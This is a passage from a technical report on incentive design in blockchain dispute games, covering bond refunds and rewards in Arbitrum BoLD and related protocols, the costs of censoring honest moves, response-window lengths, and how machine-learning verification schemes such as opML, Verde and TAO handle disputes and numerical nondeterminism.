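A standing fund could move faster, but its rules would have to let it back any history its operators had computed. Contributors would therefore have to trust the operators or limit them to a program that everyone could check. Attackers can also pool their money, and their task is easier because they choose in advance when to attack and which blocks to dispute.

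## Who receives forfeited bonds, and when

An honest defender who wins gets its own bonds back, and the attacker's forfeited bonds can usually cover its gas. But the defender has to pay for the whole defence first. Arbitrum promises a result within seven days only if honest parties can afford to take part. In an example from Arbitrum's FAQ, defending against a $1 billion attack takes about $100 million in bonds. At the current ratio of 6.46, it would take about $155 million (own calculation). A defender who could raise only $90 million might lose both the dispute and the $90 million.

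A reliable refund makes it easier to borrow money for a bond. A lender who has checked a claim knows that the claim's bond will be returned if the rest of the defence succeeds. But the lender has only days to check, and the loan is safe only if someone also pays for the remaining moves.

Arbitrum's token holders responded by funding one defender in advance. The Arbitrum Foundation (2024) asked them for 5,134 ETH: 4,234 ETH for bonds, 500 ETH for interest payments to other proposers and 400 ETH for gas. The bond money covers exactly one top-level claim, one big-step history and one small-step history. An attacker could force the defender to exceed that amount by posting one false top-level claim and two false big-step histories that go wrong at different steps, at a cost of 4,710 ETH. The honest side would then need a second small-step history, and the bond money would not cover its 79 ETH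 bond (own calculation). Raising 79 ETH is not hard, but the attacker can repeat the attack.

### A false history on the winning side

In a single-level BoLD game, the contract's record shows whom to repay, because every node below the winning root is true. The record is not enough in a game with several levels, because someone can post a false history of a block (a "frenemy") under the same true claim as the correct history, and nothing on the base layer distinguishes the two.

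Suppose Alice's true claim has gathered 6.3 of the 6.4 days it needs when the dispute moves inside a block. Her computer takes 2.5 hours to prepare the correct history. Mallory immediately posts a false one, with the correct state at the end of the block but made-up states before it. Nobody contradicts it for 2.4 hours, so Alice's claim reaches 6.4 days and wins because of Mallory's false history. Alice's history arrives a few minutes later. A program that read only the contract's record could treat Mallory as the honest defender and return her 555 ETH but not Alice's.

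One remedy is to do the accounting off the base layer. A program that knows the rollup's initial state can recompute each history and identify the true ones. Anyone can check the result, but somebody still has to authorise the payments. BoLD's first implementation used this method.

The other remedy is to let the lower-level disputes continue after the top-level claim has won, until the contract has confirmed a history in each. Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD* describes two versions. One starts a new game at each level, which gives the attacker a new censorship budget each time, so refunds could take 2 × T × L, where T is the confirmation threshold and L is the number of levels. The other keeps the disputes' existing timers, which limits the time to T × (L + 1). For Arbitrum's three levels, that is 25.6 days instead of 38.4 (own calculation). This process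 delays the refund of some of the defenders' bonds but does not delay withdrawals.

Arbitrum chose the version that keeps the timers. Honest players must therefore keep playing after the top-level claim wins, or the refund could go to a false history by default. They must also avoid posting histories that the true claim doesn't need, because the scheme guarantees refunds only for the necessary ones.

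An attacker can still recover a bond by posting a history that no honest player has reason to contest. The Arbitrum Foundation accepts this because the attacker at best breaks even. If the contract also paid a bonus, the attacker could make money by posting such histories.

### What Arbitrum pays its defenders

Arbitrum's rules treat each cost separately:

| Item | What an honest defender receives | Who pays or decides |
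|---|---|---|
| Top-level bond | all of it | the contract |
| Lower-level bonds | all of them, for necessary histories | the contract |
| Gas | the cost of necessary moves, within limits | the Arbitrum Foundation |
| Interest on the top-level bond | about 3% to 4% a year | the Arbitrum Foundation |
| Computing | nothing | – |
| Reward | 1% of the forfeited bonds | a vote of token holders |

The other 99% of the forfeited bonds goes to the treasury of the Arbitrum DAO, the organisation through which token holders govern the chain. The DAO can keep the money, burn it or pay defenders more.

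Refunding gas through the contract could cost more than the refunds are worth. Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing honest party gas costs in Arbitrum BoLD* instead describes a program that replays the dispute, works out each move an honest player would have made, and pays whoever made it first. If Mallory copies Alice's move and submits it before she does, Mallory collects the refund. Alice's later submission changes nothing in the contract, so it costs her relatively little. The Foundation also intends to cap the gas price it refunds, because players could otherwise drain the fund by overpaying. *AIP: BOLD*, the proposal to adopt BoLD, limits gas refunds to the total of the forfeited bonds.

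Interest is a small expense. Only one honest top-level bond of 3,600 ETH can earn it at a time, so Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing honest party service fees in Arbitrum BoLD* puts the maximum at 3% of that bond, or 108 ETH a year.

The reward could be attractive. One false top-level claim forfeits 3,600 ETH, so defenders would share 36 ETH in proportion to their challenge bonds. A defender who locked up 634 ETH at the lower levels would earn 5.7% in a few weeks (own calculation). But defenders can't rely on the reward, because the DAO has to vote for the payment after the attack. The vote does let token holders check which histories were true before they pay.

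Arbitrum keeps the reward low because an attacker can post the honest bonds itself and collect.

### Losing to an accomplice

Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, calculates how much an attacker saves this way. A proposer posts a false claim with a bond, and whoever defeats it receives a share a of that bond. The rest goes to a common fund. If the proposer also controls a challenger, it can respond to an honest challenge by opening a dispute with its own challenger and losing that one first. It then loses only

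(1 − a) × bond

Both sides also post collateral for the dispute, but this cancels out because the winner takes it. The table leaves out gas and lost interest (own calculations).

| Share paid to the winner (a) | Attacker's loss on a 100 ETH bond | Bond needed for a loss of 100 ETH |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ETH | no bond is large enough |
| 0.5 | 50 ETH | 200 ETH |
| 0.01 | 99 ETH | 101 ETH |

Lee uses 0.01 for Arbitrum, based on the 1% reward. The attacker would probably recover less than that, because it would have to share the reward with every other defender who posted challenge bonds.

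In Lee's model, the false claim always loses, so the attacker steals nothing. But honest challengers pay for gas and win nothing, and may eventually stop checking claims. A bond meant to make delay expensive also no longer does so.

In Optimism's validity-proof game, an attacker who challenges its own false claim recovers both bonds and loses only gas, but the claim is still rejected and honest players don't have to act. Self-challenging is much more useful to an attacker in games where a false claim delays withdrawals or forces honest players to respond before it is rejected.

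### Auctioning the win

A proposer without an accomplice can auction the right to defeat its false claim. Lee describes a smart contract in which each bidder opens a dispute against the claim before bidding. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The proposer must then lose to the winner before any other challenger, or the winner takes a deposit the proposer left in the contract. Since every other challenger will get nothing, bidders should be willing to offer nearly the whole reward.

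With n bidders whose valuations of the reward are spread evenly over a range of width μ, the proposer's average loss is

(1 − a) × bond + 2μ ÷ (n + 1)

Suppose the winner receives a full 100 ETH bond, and bidders value it at between 98 and 100 ETH. The proposer loses an average of 1 ETH with three bidders and 0.4 ETH with nine (own calculation). A more generous reward or more competition among challengers therefore helps the attacker. (Parts of the paper describe the auction as raising the proposer's costs, which contradicts this result.)

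Lee expects bidders to join as long as the winner's average gain, μ ÷ (n + 1), exceeds the cost of taking part. But only one of the n bidders wins, so each bidder's expected gain before the auction is that amount divided by n. If taking part costs 0.05 ETH, Lee's condition allows up to 38 bidders in this example, while the corrected condition allows five. With five bidders, the proposer loses about 0.7 ETH instead of about 0.1 ETH, which is still tiny compared with the bond (own calculations).

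Two other assumptions matter more. The bidders must not collude, since challengers who agreed to bid almost nothing would leave the proposer with nearly the full loss. The proposer must also be able to choose which dispute ends first, which it can do when the disputes are separate by conceding one and stalling the others. In BoLD, the proposer cannot sell first place, because defenders share the reward in proportion to their bonds.

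### Do escrow and secret challenges help?

Lee proposes two remedies. The first is to hold the reward in escrow until every challenge to the claim has finished, then pay it out by a fixed rule. If the rule pays the earliest challenger, the proposer can no longer sell the win by choosing which dispute ends first. But the proposer can still challenge itself, and an attacker who controls the order of transactions can make its own challenge the earliest. Splitting the reward equally doesn't solve this either, because an attacker with nine of the ten challengers would recover 90% of the reward (own calculation).

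The second remedy is a commit-reveal scheme. Challengers first post a hash that hides their decision and reveal the decision later, so nobody can copy a challenge after seeing it. This protects honest challengers from others who would take their reward without checking the claim. It does little against the proposer, who already knows the claim is false and can also commit to a challenge. Each challenger must also send two transactions, and the deadlines for both must allow for censorship.

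red-swan and michael-oz, in *AIP BOLD Security Analysis*, a review for the security company OpenZeppelin, suggest paying defenders more when the true claim suffers less delay. An attacker who recovers its own bond without delaying anyone has done little damage. They also suggest withholding rewards for six months and letting the DAO cancel them if it sees an attack.

Suppose an attacker can recover a whole 3,600 ETH bond after each two-week attack. If the contract pays immediately, one bond is enough to keep attacking all year. With a six-month wait, the attacker would need about 14 bonds, or roughly 50,000 ETH. But each attack would cost only about 90 ETH in interest at 5% a year, unless the DAO cancelled the payments (own calculations).

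### Using one round's winnings to pay for the next

Paying winners quickly lets them spend the money on the rest of the defence. *BATTLE* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) presents a tournament designed around this, and *BATTLE for Bitcoin* adapts that tournament to Bitcoin bridges.

Suppose an honest claimant faces 1,000 challengers and has enough money for one dispute. Each win returns its bond and pays for another dispute, so it can fight twice as many challengers in each round as in the last. After nine rounds it has defeated

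1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 challengers

It can now afford 512 disputes at once and defeats the remaining 489 challengers in the tenth round. Fighting all the challengers at once would have required 1,000 bonds. In general, defeating C challengers takes about log₂(C) rounds.

The doubling works only if each win pays for a whole new dispute, including fees. If the contract burned half of every forfeited bond, the claimant would need 16 rounds instead of ten. If it paid winners only 1%, as Arbitrum might, the claimant would need hundreds of rounds (own calculations).

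On Bitcoin, the challengers' phase takes five waiting periods per round, plus two more. With one-day periods, ten rounds take 52 days. The earlier bracket, which eliminates rival claims, can add another 60 days with about 1,000 parties. A claimant who can afford 16 disputes at the start can shorten the bracket to 36 days and the challengers' phase to 32. The 52-day and 32-day figures are this report's own calculations.

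These times are based on the assumption that censoring a move for a whole day would cost more than the attacker could gain. If each waiting period had to withstand a week of censorship, the slower schedule would take more than two years. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* also assumes that disputes do not congest the network. That seems reasonable for this example, since the largest round would require publishing about 50 MB of proof data, enough to fill Bitcoin's blocks for about two hours (own calculations).

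The guarantee covers someone defending a true claim. An honest challenger who must dispute many false claims at once still needs money for all of them, unless the bridge limits the number of simultaneous tournaments. In the bracket, an attacker's identities can also pay each other. If one attacker controlled the other 999 parties, it would lose at most ten matches to the honest claimant, so 60 days of delay would cost it about ten rewards plus fees (own calculation).

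### Burn, pay out or withhold?

Optimism's claim tree pays out forfeited bonds in full. Mofi Taiwo (2024), in *Incentivizing honesty and participation in the OP Stack's Fault Proof System*, argues that a game must reward participation as well as honesty. Paying out the full bond does this best, but an attacker who also plays the winning side gets the money back.

If the contract burns the bonds, the attacker loses them no matter which other participants it controls. But the defenders then aren't paid even for gas, so the defence depends on people with their own reasons to protect the chain, such as large depositors or the company behind it. Sending the bonds to a treasury has the same effect on most attackers, but an attacker with enough governance tokens might influence how the treasury spends the money. Holding the bonds before paying them out costs the attacker interest and gives governors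 time to stop a payment, but it also makes the reward less valuable to honest defenders, who can't know whether or when they will receive it.

For most games, the best choice is probably to pay the winner's costs and a modest reward, and burn the rest of the bond. In Dave, defeating one false claim costs about 1 ETH in gas, and Shoup estimates that delaying one very large withdrawal does about 24 ETH of harm. With a bond of 25 ETH, the contract could refund the gas and burn 24 ETH, so the attacker would lose as much as the user even if the attacker also controlled the winning side (own calculation). To keep burning 24 ETH, the contract would need a bond 1 ETH larger for each ETH of reward. A tournament that relies on winnings to fund later rounds has to pay out more, and do so before the next round begins.

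## Setting the response window against censorship and congestion

Bonds and refunds don't help a defender whose moves never reach the base layer. The response window must be long enough for the defender's moves to arrive even while an attacker tries to block them. Most optimistic rollups allow about a week, which has little to do with how long a dispute takes to play.

### Rejected blocks and bribed producers

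Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. For each block, the protocol randomly picks a validator (someone who has locked up ETH to help run the chain) to propose it, and other validators vote on it. An attacker can interfere with either the proposal or the vote.

Strong censorship requires a majority of the votes. The attacker's validators refuse to build on any block that contains an honest move, so that block drops out of the chain no matter who produced it. Offering a higher fee therefore doesn't help, even if a producer accepts it.

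In soft censorship, the attacker pays each block producer to leave the honest move out of the block. Validators accept blocks as usual, so the move gets through as soon as one producer refuses the bribe or the defender outbids it.

Strong censorship can let an attacker steal from an optimistic rollup, because the rollup's bridge will pay out on a false claim if nobody can deliver a challenge in time. It can't take ETH from an ordinary Ethereum account, since spending that ETH requires the owner's signature.

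### Six days to fork and one to play

The seven-day window comes from an estimate of how long people would need to remove a censoring majority. *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* divides it up as follows:

- In the first 24 hours, somebody detects the attack.
- Over the next five days, developers agree on a fork (a change to Ethereum's rules) that penalises the censoring validators, then write and activate it.
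- On the last day, the honest players make their moves.

This amounts to a censorship budget of six days and a nominal delay of at most one day. Designers who budget seven days for censorship alone are adding a margin. On Arbitrum One, six days of censorship would leave about eight hours for honest moves that could take about 17 hours. A 3.5-day clock on an OP Stack chain would run out before the fork was ready. Dave can use much shorter rounds only because it spreads one week's allowance over the whole dispute.

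Making the game faster saves at most the last day. A validity-proof game with a single challenge still has to wait for the fork.

The evidence for the six days is thin. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin discusses it in the forum post *I think it's ok to allow stage 1 rollups shorter withdrawal windows*. The fastest emergency fork so far, in 2016, took six days. Buterin points out that a minority of validators could respond sooner by refusing to follow the censors' chain, which needs no rule change. But he also expects such an attack to cause chaos among Ethereum's users. A reader of the earlier post noted that another fork, which reversed the theft from an investment fund called The DAO, took nearly a month.

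The plan also assumes that people would be willing to fork Ethereum to save a rollup. Someone replying to Buterin asked whether they would do it for a rollup holding $20 million. And if the attacker still had a majority after the fork, it could attack again. Contracts could extend their clocks after each fork, but Ethereum would first have to let them look up when the latest fork happened.

### The price of bribing every producer

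How long soft censorship lasts depends on money. Berger and colleagues model it as a bidding contest between a defender, Alice, and an attacker, Mallory. In each block, Alice offers the producer a tip for including her next move. Mallory sees the offer and can match it to keep the move out. Only the winner of the block pays. Alice has a budget of D and must get N moves included within T blocks.

Mallory can guarantee a win if her budget is at least

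D × (T − N + 1) ÷ N

If she has less than that, Alice can guarantee a win.

Suppose Alice needs to land two moves in ten blocks and has $100. She offers $50 in every block. Mallory can let one move through, but she has to keep the other out of the remaining nine blocks, which costs 9 × $50 = $450. If Mallory has less than $450, she runs out of money and Alice wins.

If Mallory has $450, she matches every tip up to $50 and lets any higher one through. Alice can't pay more than $50 twice, so at most one of her moves gets through. The threshold is therefore exactly $450. The same argument gives the general formula, with D ÷ N in place of $50.

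Alice has the advantage because she pays for only N blocks, while Mallory has to pay for nearly all the others. For BoLD on Arbitrum, Berger and colleagues assume a week of about 50,000 blocks, 60 honest moves and an attacker willing to spend the $10 billion at stake:

(50,000 − 60 + 1) ÷ 60 = 832

Alice needs 1/832 of Mallory's budget, or about $12 million. That pays for a tip of just over $200,000 on each move.

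She doesn't have to start that high. If she tried an ordinary tip for ten minutes before raising it on each move, she would waste at most 3,000 blocks, but she would need to have about $12.8 million ready (own calculation). L2BEAT's *Cont*, a discussion of shorter windows, also notes that defenders recover their bonds but not their tips. Arbitrum's gas refunds would cover little of the tips, because the Arbitrum Foundation intends to cap the gas price it refunds, and $200,000 for a move of 500,000 gas is about 200,000 gwei per unit of gas (own calculation).

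### Producers who follow the default rules

About 2% of block producers use Ethereum's standard software to choose transactions, which fills the block in order of tip per unit of gas. Mallory therefore can't pay them to leave out only Alice's transaction. She has to fill the block with transactions that tip at least as much per unit of gas as Alice's. Berger and colleagues assumed a limit of 30 million gas per block and 500,000 gas for a BoLD move. Mallory would then have to buy 29.5 million gas at Alice's rate, for about 60 times Alice's total tip.

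About 1,000 of the week's blocks come from these producers. If Alice offers the same tip throughout, Mallory does best to let 59 moves through in blocks that are expensive to censor. She still has to censor the other 941 at 60 tips each, and 49,000 ordinary blocks at one tip each:

(941 × 60 + 49,000) ÷ 60 = 1,758

Alice can raise this ratio to 1,786 by varying her tips, so she needs about $5.6 million. Thus 2% of producers account for more than half of what Mallory has to spend.

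The gas limit has since doubled to 60 million, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *protocol priorities update 2026* (2026). If 2% of producers still follow the default rules and tips are equal, Alice now needs about $3.7 million (own calculation).

### Inclusion lists, and why Ethereum has put them off

A proposal called FOCIL (fork-choice enforced inclusion lists) could take some of this power away from the producer by having a committee of several validators each list transactions that the next block has to contain. Mallory would have to bribe all of them, because one honest list is enough to require a transaction's inclusion.

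Suppose the committee has 20 members and Alice offers $10,000, to be shared by everyone who lists her move. If 19 members accept a bribe, the last one can earn the whole $10,000 by listing it. To be sure of excluding the move, Mallory has to offer each member $10,000, or $200,000 per block. Mallory paid the same amount before, but Alice's tip is now only a twentieth as large, so Alice's total falls to about $600,000. Berger and colleagues proved that with slightly more than this, Alice's chance of losing is negligible.

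However, Mallory may have a cheaper option, which is to pay the producer not to publish a block at all. She would have to cover everything the producer would have earned from the block, including Alice's tip, but she could ignore the committee. If the tip is much larger than the other earnings, Alice needs close to $12 million again (own calculation). L2BEAT raises the same concern. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) finds a similar price in a related design, where censoring a transaction for a second block requires paying that block's producer the entire reward.

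No rollup can rely on inclusion lists yet. In April, the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #9* (2026) named FOCIL as the main feature of Hegotá, an upgrade planned for 2027. Eight of Ethereum's 11 client programs had prototypes, according to *FOCIL Readiness for Hegotá*. But on December 3, core developers agreed to drop FOCIL from the upgrade, as Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026) reported. FOCIL's champions led the withdrawal, and all six teams that build execution software supported it. The developers considered the design too complex and wanted to concentrate on signatures that quantum computers can't break. They still had to ratify the decision the following week.

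### Ten disputes at once

The $12 million estimate covers one dispute. Suppose Mallory posts ten false claims and Alice has to answer them in parallel, as BoLD requires. If each needs 60 moves, Alice has 600 to land:

600 × $10 billion ÷ (50,000 − 600 + 1) = $121 million

The nine extra claims add about $109 million to Alice's costs, while their top-level bonds cost Mallory about $65 million (own calculations), which is a small amount for somebody prepared to spend $10 billion.

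This calculation depends on the model's limit of one honest move per block. In practice, Alice could put ten replies into one transaction. She would then have 60 transactions to land and would again need about $12 million. Sending ten separate transactions to the same block would save less. Mallory can win by blocking any one dispute, so each transaction would need its own $200,000 tip.

Ethereum now caps a transaction at about 16.78 million gas (explained before the change in Wahrstätter, 2025, *Fusaka Update*), so one bundle can hold about 33 BoLD moves. The contract must also accept the rest of a bundle when somebody has already made one of its moves. Otherwise, Mallory could make the whole bundle fail by copying a single move. Large bundles are also easier to crowd out of a default producer's block. To exclude a full bundle, Mallory has to buy only about 2.6 times as much gas as Alice,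 compared with 119 times for a single move (own calculations).

Berger and colleagues also assume that block producers care only about the current block. That seems reasonable for a small validator, which rarely proposes one. A company that produces many blocks might hold out for larger bribes, or refuse them because a huge theft would reduce the value of its own ETH.

Finally, the model leaves out the base fee, a charge on every unit of gas that rises when blocks are more than half full. Mallory would have to pay it on all the gas she buys to fill a default producer's block, so this kind of censorship probably costs more than in the model. But she could also try to drive up the base fee to drain Alice's budget. Berger and colleagues leave open how well she could do by combining this tactic with censorship.

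### Running out of block space

Honest moves can be late even if nobody bribes a producer, because thousands of replies may have to compete for the same blocks.

The limit of 60 million gas per block overstates the space available. The base fee rises by up to an eighth with each full block. *From 60M to 200M*, a simulation of Ethereum's fees based on transactions from 2026, starts with a base fee of about 0.085 gwei. From there, 60 full blocks in a row would raise it to 100 gwei in 12 minutes, and another 14 would take it past the 500 gwei that Arbitrum plans for (own calculations). Over any longer period, blocks have to average about half full, or 30 million gas:

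30 million × 7,200 blocks = 216 billion gas per day

This is enough for 432,000 BoLD moves a day, or for fighting about 16,000 false claims to the end at Shoup's estimate of 13.3 million gas each. At a sustainable rate, the honest moves against a thousand false claims would take about an hour and a half, even if nobody else used Ethereum, so the earlier estimate of 44 minutes of full blocks is too optimistic (own calculations).

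The table uses the earlier example of an attacker with 3 million ETH in a single-level BoLD game. The figures assume that the honest side gets all the sustainable space (own calculations).

| Bond (ETH) | False claims | Honest party's gas | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150,000 | 2 trillion | 9.2 days |
| 200 | 15,000 | 200 billion | 22 hours |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 20 billion | 2.2 hours |

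With a 20 ETH bond, the honest side could lose a one-week game even if it had unlimited money and nobody censored it. A 200 ETH bond is safer, but if other users left the honest side only a quarter of the block space, its moves would take 3.7 days, leaving little more than three days for censorship. Block space therefore sets a minimum bond, separate from any target for the resource ratio.

Congestion also weakens BoLD's guarantee that more false claims don't prolong a dispute. The guarantee assumes a fixed nominal delay, but that delay grows with the number of claims once the moves no longer fit into the available blocks. Dave mostly avoids this problem because the honest party plays only three matches at a time.

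Ethereum should soon have more block space. Developers agreed on a gas limit of at least 200 million after the next upgrade, Glamsterdam (Beiko, 2026, *Soldøgn Interop Recap*). They have tentatively scheduled the upgrade for January 26, 2027. The limit would climb to that level over about four hours after the upgrade, and the sustainable rate would rise to 100 million gas per block.

A dispute game might not be able to handle 3.3 times as many claims, because Glamsterdam also changes how much gas operations use. It counts the gas for creating new stored data separately, with its own limit in each block. BoLD moves write a lot of new data, so each could use more gas than it does today. Designers should measure how much gas a move uses under the new rules before they rely on the extra space.

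### L2BEAT's cut from seven days to five

L2BEAT rates rollups in stages. A Stage 1 rollup may have a security council that can change its contracts immediately, while Stage 2 is meant to come close to the security of Ethereum. L2BEAT used to require a window of at least seven days for both stages, but has since reduced the minimum to five days for Stage 1 only. The change allows Arbitrum One, Base, OP Mainnet, Ink and Unichain to shorten their windows without losing their Stage 1 rating.

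L2BEAT reasons that users of a Stage 1 rollup already accept risks, such as a compromised council, that are more likely than a hostile majority of validators. The window therefore has to cover only soft censorship and network failures. L2BEAT allows one day for soft censorship and four days for network failures. Four days is eight times Buterin's upper bound of 12 hours for a network failure, a bound he based on a software fault that split Ethereum in 2016.

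The single day for soft censorship is harder to justify. L2BEAT calculates that a tip of about $14 million would get a transaction included within a day against an attacker with $100 billion. But its analysis assumes that the honest side has to get only one move included, because that move extends the window to seven days. L2BEAT's announcement doesn't make such an extension a condition of Stage 1. Without the extension, the honest side has to get all its moves included in the time that remains.

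The table shows what a defender needs against a $10 billion attacker. L2BEAT calculated the figures for one move in one day and one move in seven days, and Berger and colleagues calculated the figure for 60 moves in seven days. The other figures are this report's own calculations, using the same formula.

| Moves to land | 1 day | 5 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.4 million | $0.3 million | $0.2 million |
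| 60 | $84 million | $17 million | $12 million |
| 600 | $909 million | $169 million | $121 million |

If a network failure used up four of the five days, a defender who had to get 60 moves included would need $84 million instead of $1.4 million. The five-day minimum therefore looks reasonable for a game that needs only one or two moves or extends its window automatically, but it is much weaker for a long bisection game.

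*Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* gives a rougher estimate that happens to be close to five days. It assumes that 99% of block producers censor the defender's moves, so each move needs about three hours to have a 99.99% chance of being included, and 35 moves need about 4.5 days. This is too cautious for a chess clock, because the moves share one time allowance and a quick move leaves more time for the rest. The defender would need only about 20 hours to have a 99.99% chance of getting all 35 moves included (own calculation).

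### Is a shorter wait worth it?

Buterin wanted to go further and allow windows of one or two days for Stage 1. Most users avoid the wait by using intermediaries, who pay them immediately for a fee and wait out the window themselves. According to Hart, who works on one such service, Across, intermediaries may charge 2% or more when a lot of money is leaving a rollup at once, because few of them want to lock up $10 million for a week. He expected a one-day window to cap the fee at about 0.25%. Greg, from the development company ChainSafe, predicted that intermediaries' cost of capital would fall by only 20% to 30%, because locking up money for a day would still be fairly expensive and margins are already low.

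Several people objected that a shorter window would allow a hostile majority of validators to steal billions of dollars. Buterin answered that the attackers would risk losing millions of ETH in penalties, which is probably more than they could steal. One critic replied that attackers could make up for the penalties by betting against the price of ETH beforehand. Another feared that rollups would have less reason to reach Stage 2, because they might have to return to a longer wait.

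A supporter of a two-day window suggested that an attack would be exponentially less likely to succeed than with a one-day window. The bribery model doesn't support this, since doubling the window only halves what the defender needs. A commenter on L2BEAT's discussion raised what seems a more serious objection, that a determined attacker would combine methods. The attacker could flood the defender's computer with traffic, push the defender's transaction out of the queue and bribe producers at the same time. L2BEAT's sum of one day and four days allows for bribery and network trouble one after the other, but nobody has modelled how they might reinforce each other.

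### Windows that lengthen under attack

A contract could keep the window short and extend it only when something seems wrong. Buterin suggested that any one member of a rollup's security council should be able to lengthen it to seven days or more. One day is too short for most of a council to respond to a bug, or for a newcomer to set up a node, check the software and risk 3,600 ETH on a claim, but it is long enough for one member to trigger an extension. A malicious member could extend the window without cause, so another participant proposed allowing two or three independent validity proofs to override the extension.

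In 2023, Ed Felten proposed an automatic test for censorship in which a contract counts the chain's empty slots. When a majority rejects honest producers' blocks, those producers' slots stay empty. Suppose at least 10% of producers are honest. Over 688 slots, or about 2.3 hours, a majority that rejected all their blocks would leave about 69 slots empty on average. The chance that it would leave 34 or fewer empty is about one in a million, so a count that low is good evidence that no strong censorship took place.

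Attackers could wait until they knew the next 64 producers were all on their side, so the test had to be 64 slots longer. Repeating a failed test until it passed would make the result meaningless unless each repeat was stricter. Felten abandoned the idea in 2024 because of a further weakness. An empty-slot test would also miss ordinary bribery, since bribed producers still publish their blocks.

The simplest trigger is the one in L2BEAT's analysis, where the first honest move restores the full window. A defender then has to beat the censor only once before getting more time, although the trigger doesn't detect censorship itself. It also makes delay cheap, because anyone willing to lose a challenger's bond could challenge a true claim and make everybody wait a week.

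A participant in Buterin's discussion suggested limiting the amount instead, so that the bridge could release 1% of its deposits after one day and the rest after seven. Most users would rarely notice the limit, and a thief who censored the honest side for a day could take at most $100 million from a $10 billion rollup. If the thief would spend no more than that on bribes, a defender could get 60 moves included in a day with about $840,000 instead of $84 million (own calculation).

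## How machine-learning verification schemes time and price disputes

A rollup's defender can usually compute a reply on an ordinary server within hours. When a dispute is over training or running a large neural network, each reply may need expensive graphics processors (GPUs), and honest parties using different machines may get different results. Researchers have nevertheless adapted dispute games to this setting, mainly for markets where customers pay strangers to run models.

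*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024), an early design, posts a model's output on a blockchain and settles disputes about it by bisection. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of game to training, and *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that tolerates small numerical differences. Two other designs have a committee rerun the work instead of playing a game. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) does this for inference, which means running a trained model, and *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does it for training.

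| Scheme | Who can start a check | Smallest part checked | Who checks it | Deposits | Missed deadline | Many challengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opML | any staked verifier | one instruction | the contract | both sides | a penalty | delay grows with their number |
| Verde | the providers hired for the job | one operator | the client or another referee | not specified | not specified | a footnote, with no bound |
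| TAO | anyone with a deposit, plus random audits | one operator | a proof or a committee | both sides | loses the round | no analysis |
| EigenAI | anyone | the whole inference | a committee | the operator's stake | not specified | no analysis |
| OVIG | nobody, since audits are random | a stretch of training | a committee | the provider | not specified | does not arise |

An operator here is one basic calculation within a network, such as a matrix multiplication. (In EigenAI, the word also means the company that runs the model.)

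### Two honest machines, two answers

Computers round after each addition, so two machines that add the same numbers in different orders can get different totals without either making a mistake. Suppose both machines keep three significant digits and add 1,000, 4 and 4. The first adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same with the second 4, so its total is 1,000. The second adds the two 4s first, then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

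Different types of GPU split long sums into pieces differently, which can change the result. The difference is usually tiny, but any difference produces a completely different hash. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali point out in *Game of Coding* (2026) that a dispute game would then treat an honest result as false. Two honest parties could bisect down to an operator that both had computed properly, and one of them would lose its deposit.

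One solution is to make every machine round in the same way. opML uses fixed-point arithmetic, which slightly reduces accuracy, and floating-point arithmetic done in software. Verde's RepOps library fixes the order of additions. On an A100 GPU, RepOps made a Llama model with 1 billion parameters take 67% longer to train and 58% longer to run. On the smaller T4, the increases were 374% and 218%. This slows every honest run, whether or not anyone disputes it. Verde also needs at least two providers for each job, so training the same model on A100s would take about 3.3 times as much GPU time as one ordinary run (own calculation). RepOps currently guarantees matching results only for runs on a single GPU, but developers increasingly train models on many.

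EigenAI fixes the type of GPU, the driver and the software for each request. In 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs, Alves and colleagues got identical results every time, and inference took only 1.8% longer. But results from A100s never matched those from H100s, so an honest verifier with the wrong GPU would vote against an honest operator. Faulty memory also changed some results during testing, and operators now have to use error-correcting memory.

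TAO and OVIG accept small differences between results instead. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU, measured how far each operator's results differed, and set TAO's limits at three times the largest differences. The system then raised no disputes over 1,000 honest runs. However, a true rate of 0.3% could also produce no disputes in 1,000 runs, and at that rate a service with a million requests a day would have 3,000 accidental disputes daily (own calculation). Yao and colleagues also assume that only the provider is dishonest, so their tests don't show whether a hostile customer could find inputs on which honest machines differ by more than the limits. They acknowledge that new hardware or software could cause "benign disputes" until somebody recalibrates the limits.

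OVIG compares gradients, the numbers that determine how each training step changes the network. Su and colleagues tested limits calibrated for one setup on honest training in another. The limits rejected 0.055% of the training stretches they checked on average, and 1.1% in the worst case, which involved a change of dataset. One rejected stretch is enough to fail an audit. If the whole committee saw the same differences, an honest provider would fail an audit of 25 stretches 1.4% of the time at the average rate and 24% of the time at the worst (own calculations). Both figures exceed the 0.5% that Su and colleagues assume for a whole job when they calculate deposits, so a designer should recalibrate the limits for each dataset.

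### From a whole run to one operator

opML ends with a single instruction, which a contract can easily run. The difficulty is reaching it, because the simple virtual machine that defines these instructions can't use a GPU and holds at most 4 GB, while a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 26 GB. The players therefore first bisect over the network's operators, which they can compute on GPUs. They use the virtual machine only inside the disputed operator and load only the data it needs. Conway and colleagues estimate that this makes the computation tens to hundreds of times faster.

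In Verde, the providers save checkpoints during training. A checkpoint holds the network's parameters and the state of the optimizer, the program that updates them. If two providers return different results, the dispute goes as follows:

1. Each sends the referee the hashes of its checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
2. Both rerun the training between that checkpoint and the one before it, saving more closely spaced checkpoints. They repeat this until they disagree about a single training step.
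3. Both rerun that step and send a hash for every operator in it. The referee finds the first operator on which they differ.
4. If they disagree about which operator belongs there, the referee consults the client's description of the model. If they disagree about its input, a hash proof or an earlier operator's output settles the matter. The referee has to rerun the operator only if they disagree about its output.

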